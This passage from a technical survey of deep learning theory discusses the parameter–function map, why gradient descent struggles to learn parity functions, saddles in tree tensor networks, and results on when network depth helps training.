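The first row covers kernel methods, which combine fixed features of the input and train only the output weights. Very wide networks in the nearly linear regime behave similarly. Fixing the features makes both the class and the map as simple as possible, but the features then cannot adapt to the data. To match a teacher neuron, a fixed layer must already contain a neuron that points in nearly the same direction. Covering the possible directions with a grid of ten values for each of ten weights would take ten billion neurons. In Chizat and Bach's experiments on several synthetic problems, training only the output weights needed a number of neurons exponential in the dimension, whereas moving the neurons needed only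 slightly more than the smallest exact solution.

This evidence is limited because it comes from small problems with known solutions, but it suggests that convexity makes training easy partly by leaving out what makes networks useful. A convex class of functions can also be too small to be useful, like the linear functions.

### The parameter–function map as the main cause

Zach Furman (January 2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the map is mainly responsible for what networks can learn. He presents this as a hypothesis. His argument has three steps:

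1. Networks train reasonably well with many optimisers and settings, so the details of the optimiser are probably secondary, and the loss function determines most of the behaviour.
2. The loss function is a composition of the map and a simple, usually convex, measure of distance to the target.
3. The same distance measure also serves models that learn far less well, such as polynomials. The difference must therefore lie mostly in the map.

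A loss that is convex in function space never rises above its starting value along a straight line to a function with lower loss. On this view, a network is easy to train if small changes to its weights let it follow nearly straight paths to good functions. Furman suggests that simple programs lie on the paths to more complex ones that share parts with them, so that gradient descent can build a solution in stages. He calls this last part speculative and the overall case "not an airtight argument".

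Deep linear networks are the clearest evidence for the hypothesis. In the chains described earlier, adding layers slowed training enormously, even though it changed only the map from parameters to functions and left the function class and the loss the same. The extra term in the quadratic network is a similar case.

Some earlier results count against step 1. In Eshima and Yamada's experiments, SGD and Adam reached different solutions with the same map. The starting weights matter too, as they did in the linear chains. Step 3 is also weaker than it looks, because doubling the weight of two errors in the bottleneck example created a spurious minimum even though the map and the class stayed fixed. The distance measure probably matters less in over-parameterised networks, whose outputs can reach every point.

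Readers of the post pointed out that learning also depends on the target function. One gave the example of parities, which output whether an odd number of chosen input bits are 1. Networks learn these very slowly when the number of chosen bits is large. Furman added pseudorandom functions. The weights of a large network can encode such a function, but if gradient descent could learn it in a practical number of steps, it would break modern cryptography. The map therefore cannot make every representable function learnable, and any property that explains success must also pick out the right targets. Another reader objected that architecture and altered copies of the training data both affect how well networks generalise, so a universal preference for simple functions cannot be the whole explanation. The effect of architecture is compatible with Furman's view, because architecture changes the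 map, but altering the training data does not change the map.

The hypothesis does not yet favour depth or width, because both change the map and Furman leaves open which property of the map makes a target learnable.

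## Hard targets and what depth makes learnable

The parities mentioned in the last section are the standard example of functions that a network can represent but gradient descent struggles to learn. Let the input x have d entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The parity of a subset S of the entries is

p_S(x) = ∏_{i∈S} xᵢ,

which is +1 if an even number of the entries in S are −1, and −1 otherwise. A two-layer ReLU network with |S| + 1 hidden neurons and modest weights computes it exactly, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out, because the product depends only on the sum of the entries in S. Finding S from examples is also easy with the right algorithm. Each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations from roughly d examples. Yet gradient descent on ordinary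 networks fails even at moderate d.

### Why gradient descent misses parity

The usual explanation comes from the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. The learner chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over all examples, accurate to within a tolerance τ, but never sees individual examples. Gradient descent on the population loss roughly fits the model, because each gradient is an average of this kind.

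Since y is either +1 or −1, one can write φ(x, y) as a(x) + b(x)y. Its average is then

E[a(x)] + E[b(x)p_S(x)],

and only the second term depends on S. The 2ᵈ parities are mutually perpendicular functions, so the squares of the second term, summed over all subsets, add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² subsets can therefore make it larger than τ. For all the others, E[a(x)] is an acceptable answer, from which the learner finds out only that S is not one of those few. With d = 50 and τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of about 10¹⁵ subsets, so for some subsets the learner needs about a billion queries.

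Any explanation of easy training that applies to every target would therefore wrongly imply that hard targets are easy to learn. The theorems for m ≥ n avoid this problem only because they concern the training loss.

Shoshani and Shamir explain two gaps in the statistical-query result. It allows an adversary to choose the errors, whereas real gradients are exact or have random noise. It also shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, not that a particular parity is hard. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) addresses the first gap by proving that gradient descent with a little random noise cannot learn the class of parities in polynomially many steps. The second gap matters because training also fails on one fixed target, the parity of all d entries.

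Shoshani and Shamir close this gap for two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights and Gaussian noise in every step. They measure success by the average of f(x)·p_S(x), which is 1 for a network that computes the parity. For any fixed S, this average stays below e^(−|S|/18) in absolute value with high probability, unless the width, the number of steps or another setting is exponentially large in |S|. For a network with 2,001 hidden neurons trained on the parity of 2,000 entries for 50,000 steps with noise of variance 1, the bound is below 10⁻⁴⁸.

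The reason is that the gradient for a neuron with incoming weights w depends on how well the parity correlates with the neuron's on–off pattern. For random w, the mean square of this correlation is below 6e^(−|S|/4). Some exceptional weights have a much larger correlation, such as equal weights on all the entries in S, but the noisy descent is almost a random walk and is very unlikely to find them. The proof relies on the correlation loss and the symmetry of the noise. No such theorem can hold for every architecture, because one can build a contrived network in which SGD carries out Gaussian elimination.

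### Tree tensor networks

Studying how a hard target affects the loss landscape requires a model that can represent such targets and is still simple enough to analyse. Deep linear networks cannot represent hard targets. Kernel methods cannot either, because evaluating a kernel predictor takes about as much computation as learning it, so no kernel predictor is easy to run but hard to learn. Furman and colleagues therefore study tree tensor networks.

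A tree tensor network is a tree in which every node holds an array of trainable weights. Each node takes one vector from each of its children, or directly from the input, and sends one vector towards the root. Its output is linear in each incoming vector separately, but not in all of them together, just as xy is linear in x and in y but not in the pair. An edge's bond dimension is the length of the vector passed along it. If every node has one child, the model is a deep linear network.

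With branches, the network can compute logical formulas. The vector (1, 0) represents the bit 0, and (0, 1) represents the bit 1. A node for a gate g with two inputs has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 weights. The weight at position (a, b, c) is 1 if g(a, b) = c and 0 otherwise, so the node turns the vectors for a and b into the vector for g(a, b). Three nodes can compute the formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄). On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the two AND nodes output the vectors for 1 and 0, and the OR node outputs the vector for 1.

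In this way a tree tensor network can compute any Boolean formula that uses each variable at most once. One such formula is the parity of d bits, which has an exclusive-or (XOR) gate at each of its d − 1 nodes and so needs 8(d − 1) weights. The statistical-query argument therefore applies to these networks too.

### A benign landscape with flat saddles

The main theorem of Furman and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is that every minimum-norm local minimum is global for any realisable target, so parity has no bad minima of this kind. A node's weights can be arranged as a matrix with one column for each component of the vector on one of its edges. If the columns are linearly dependent, the node does not use the edge's full capacity, and the network is rank-deficient there. A further theorem shows that every critical point that is not a global minimum is rank-deficient somewhere. In the two-weight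 example, a weight must therefore be zero, as at the saddle at the origin.

The proof of the main theorem constructs a way down from any other minimum-norm critical point:

1. At such a point, some edges have a spare direction that the nodes at both ends ignore. Take a connected group of N nodes joined by such edges.
2. Change all N nodes by an amount proportional to t, so that they pass a signal along the spare directions. If only some of them changed, the signal would reach a node that ignores it, and the output would stay the same.
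3. The output therefore changes by t^N·U, where U is a pattern that one can choose to reduce the error. The loss changes by −c·t^N plus a term of order t^(2N), with c > 0, so it falls when t is small.

The same construction suggests why descent can be slow. The descent path gets flatter as more nodes have to change together. With t = 0.1, the loss falls by an amount of order 10⁻² for two nodes and 10⁻²⁰ for twenty.

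Step 2 requires the minimum-norm condition. In a counterexample with three leaf nodes and a central node, the network gets one entry of the target wrong. Correcting it requires three sets of zero weights to grow together, which lowers the loss by an amount of order δ³ when each grows by δ. But the central node responds to the spare directions, so these changes also disturb other outputs and raise the loss by an amount of order δ². For small δ the increase is larger than the decrease, so the point is a spurious minimum. The minimum-norm condition holds exactly when the weights at the two ends of every edge are balanced, as in w₁² = w₂² for the two-weight example. Weight decay helps to avoid such spurious minima because it shrinks any imbalance. In continuous time, a penalty of λ/2 times the squared weights multiplies the imbalance by e^(−2λt).

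The theorems also assume squared error, a tree-shaped network and a target that the network can represent exactly. Furman and colleagues cite counterexamples for when each assumption is dropped. For instance, a network with three or more branches can have spurious minima if every edge carries a single number and the target needs more. Both theorems concern the population loss, so they do not cover a small training set. Furman and colleagues proved both theorems in Lean with the help of AI models. Doing so exposed a case they had not handled, a target that is zero everywhere, which they then fixed. The Lean proofs do not cover the parity result below.

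### The saddle for parity

Furman and colleagues take a balanced tree for the parity of d inputs, where d is a power of two and at least 4, and set every weight to ½. The network then gives "even" and "odd" a score of ½ each. They describe this as having "halfway" learned the target, although the output is the same for every input.

This point is a saddle of order at least d/2, meaning that moving the weights by a small distance δ lowers the loss by at most a constant times δ^(d/2+1). The remaining error changes sign whenever any input bit changes. A node with equal weights adds its inputs, so the positive and negative parts cancel. Any reduction in the error therefore requires changing the root and all d/2 nodes that read the inputs. With 32 inputs that is 17 nodes, and moving the weights by 0.1 lowers the loss by at most a constant times 10⁻¹⁷. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the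 true order is d − 2, which they checked numerically for 4 and 8 inputs.

The flatness depends on the target as well as the network. Suppose the same 32-input tree has to copy one input bit to the output. The point with all weights at ½ is again critical, but changing only the five nodes between that input and the root is enough to lower the loss by an amount of order δ⁵.

It remains a conjecture that such saddles make hard targets hard. The result does not show that training comes near this saddle, or that it stays there for long if it does. The hardness results also concern different settings. The statistical-query theorem covers an unknown subset, and Shoshani and Shamir's theorem covers ReLU networks. Even so, hard targets in this model have no bad minimum-norm minima either, so the absence of such minima cannot explain why practical targets are easy.

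### Functions that need depth

If the target matters this much, depth could help because some targets suit deep networks. Many theorems show that depth affects what networks can express. A depth separation is a proof that deep networks can approximate some function with a moderate number of neurons, while shallower networks need exponentially many.

Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, prove a strong separation between two- and three-layer networks for functions with bounded slope on inputs of length at most 1. A three-layer network can approximate each of their functions to any accuracy ε with a size polynomial in the input dimension d and 1/ε. A two-layer network cannot reach an error below 0.05 unless its width or its weights are exponential in d. When scaled to the same slope and input size, earlier separations ruled out only much smaller errors,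 such as those below a constant times d⁻⁵, which is about 10⁻¹⁰ when d = 100.

The hard function comes from the inner product modulo 2, which takes two strings of bits and outputs whether the number of positions where both are 1 is odd. If one string is fixed, this is the parity of a subset of the other's bits. The function used to show what a third layer can express is closely related to parities, which are very hard to learn by gradient descent, and the theorem does not show that gradient descent can find the three-layer solution.

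### Is depth useful only when shallow networks do well?

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, argue that the strongest depth separations are of little use in training. They study fractals such as the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. The task is to tell points in the set from points in the gaps.

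A deep network can classify the points with few neurons by folding the pieces on top of one another, so that the next layers handle all of them at once. For 20 rounds of removal, this construction needs 41 layers of 10 neurons each. With six layers it needs 5,120 neurons per layer, and with four layers about 5 million. Shallow networks provably need width that grows exponentially with the number of rounds to classify every point correctly.

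A shallow network's overall accuracy depends on where the negative examples lie. Suppose half of all examples are positive. If most negative examples lie in the large gaps from the first few rounds, a shallow network that finds only those gaps is right most of the time. If all the negative examples lie in the tiny gaps from the last round, a shallow network of moderate width does little better than guessing.

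Gradient descent also fails for deep networks in that second case. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that, for a randomly initialised network of any fixed depth and width, the gradient of the population loss is close to zero with high probability if the fractal is deep enough. They conjecture that, in general, gradient descent cannot learn a distribution with a deep network if no shallow network can approximate it.

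Image data are consistent with the conjecture. In the ImageNet results they cite, a network with one hidden layer has the right class among its top five guesses for 25% of images, and a three-layer network does for 60%. Shallow networks therefore do much better than chance on this task, and deeper ones improve on them. But this evidence is indirect, since the proof covers one family of artificial distributions. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2021) summarises later work by Malach and others that extends the argument. If a three-layer network cannot approximate a target efficiently, gradient methods are also prone to fail with deeper networks.

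### Cases where descent uses the extra layer

Safran and Lee prove that gradient descent can benefit from extra depth. Their target is 1 inside a ball centered at the origin, with a radius between 1 and 2, and 0 outside it. The deeper model has one hidden layer followed by a second nonlinearity that clips the output to between 0 and 1. The hidden neurons can approximate a smooth function of the distance from the origin, and the clipping turns this into a sharp boundary.

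Gradient descent learns the target to any accuracy, using a number of examples, neurons and steps that is polynomial in the dimension d. Without the clipping, no two-layer network of less than exponential width gets its squared error below a constant times d⁻⁴ for a suitable distribution of inputs. This does not refute Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's conjecture, because d⁻⁴ is only 10⁻⁸ when d is 100, and a shallow network could still have a small error. Safran and Lee also show that, for another distribution, standard gradient descent on the two-layer network cannot get below a constant error in less than exponential time.

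The theorem relies on strong assumptions: the input distribution must look the same in every direction, and the target must depend only on distance from the origin. The hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, so gradient descent in effect trains a single neuron on fixed features. The theorem shows that an extra nonlinearity can help gradient descent, but not that gradient descent can learn useful features in several layers.

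Daniely (2026) proves in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* that a deep residual network can learn a hierarchy of labels. Each training example comes with a list of labels. The simplest are signs of low-degree polynomials of the input, and each higher label is the sign of a low-degree polynomial of labels below it. In an image, for example, "dark region" might be a simple label, "wheel" a higher one and "car" one higher still. If the degree is constant, the network learns all the labels with a number of examples, neurons and training steps polynomial in the number of labels, the input dimension, the size of the polynomials' coefficients and the desired accuracy. The algorithm does not need to know the hierarchy.

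Training adds one layer at a time:

1. Each new layer has random incoming weights, which stay fixed, and outgoing weights that start at zero. Only the outgoing weights train, with a small penalty. Layers that have not trained yet pass their input on unchanged, so the problem is convex.
2. The first layer learns the simplest labels. Its predictions have the right sign but may be far from +1 or −1.
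3. Further layers sharpen these predictions. They can approximate the function 1.5z − 0.5z³, which moves a prediction of 0.5 to 0.69, then to 0.87 and then to 0.98.
4. Once the predictions are sharp enough, the next layer can learn the next level of labels from them, and the process repeats.

Parity shows how much the extra labels help. Suppose each 32-bit example comes with the parities of 16 pairs of bits, 8 groups of four, 4 groups of eight, the 2 halves, and all 32 bits. These 31 labels correspond to the nodes in the tree of XOR gates. Each label is the product of two simpler ones, so the labels form a five-level hierarchy and Daniely's theorem applies. If the only label is the parity of all 32 bits, gradient descent faces the hard problem described above.

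Daniely's hierarchies can contain any function that a polynomial-size circuit computes, including functions that require very deep networks. Earlier theories, such as *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), also had networks learn complex features from simpler ones, but Daniely says the targets in previous work needed only logarithmic depth.

The theorem requires every example to carry all its labels, whereas a real image usually comes with one. Daniely argues that the internet supplies labels at many levels of difficulty, and proves that a hierarchy emerges if a teacher who computes with a circuit also provides enough random majority votes over the circuit's gates. Whether real data have such a hierarchy is an open empirical question. The theorem also uses an unusual loss function and far more layers than seem necessary. It requires about 1,600 layers per level of the hierarchy with 10,000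 examples and a value of ¼ for the constants that measure how robustly each label depends on simpler ones.

### Structure that descent can find from one label

In some cases gradient descent could find the intermediate steps without extra labels. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues) analyses a simplified version of layer-by-layer training with small initial weights. At each layer, the method keeps the directions in the previous layer's output that correlate most strongly with the label, either directly or through their squares, and passes them through random neurons to the next layer. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, this method matched or beat gradient descent when there was little data and at early stages of training.

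Their example has d Gaussian inputs. A few hidden features are polynomials of degree k in the inputs, another feature is quadratic in the hidden features, and the label is a polynomial of degree p in that last feature. The label then has degree 2kp in the inputs, and a kernel method that learns it in one step needs about d^(2kp) examples. The layered method can first recover the hidden features, which takes about d^(k+ε) examples if there are d^ε hidden features. For d = 100, k = p = 2 and ten hidden features, that is about 10⁵ examples instead of 10¹⁶, ignoring constants.

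The saving requires each step to have low degree and to leave a correlation with the label that the previous layer can detect. The intermediate steps of parity leave no such correlation. With uniformly random inputs, the parity of 32 bits is uncorrelated with any product of fewer than 32 of them, so the parity of a pair looks like noise even though it is a useful intermediate step. A deep network can represent all the intermediate parities, but the final label alone does not guide gradient descent toward the right ones.

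In these positive results, the structure of the target therefore determines whether gradient descent succeeds, and depth lets gradient descent use that structure one step at a time. The results do not show that training all layers together, as practitioners do, works the same way, because Safran and Lee keep the hidden layer fixed, Daniely trains one layer at a time, and Dandi and colleagues analyse a substitute for gradient descent.
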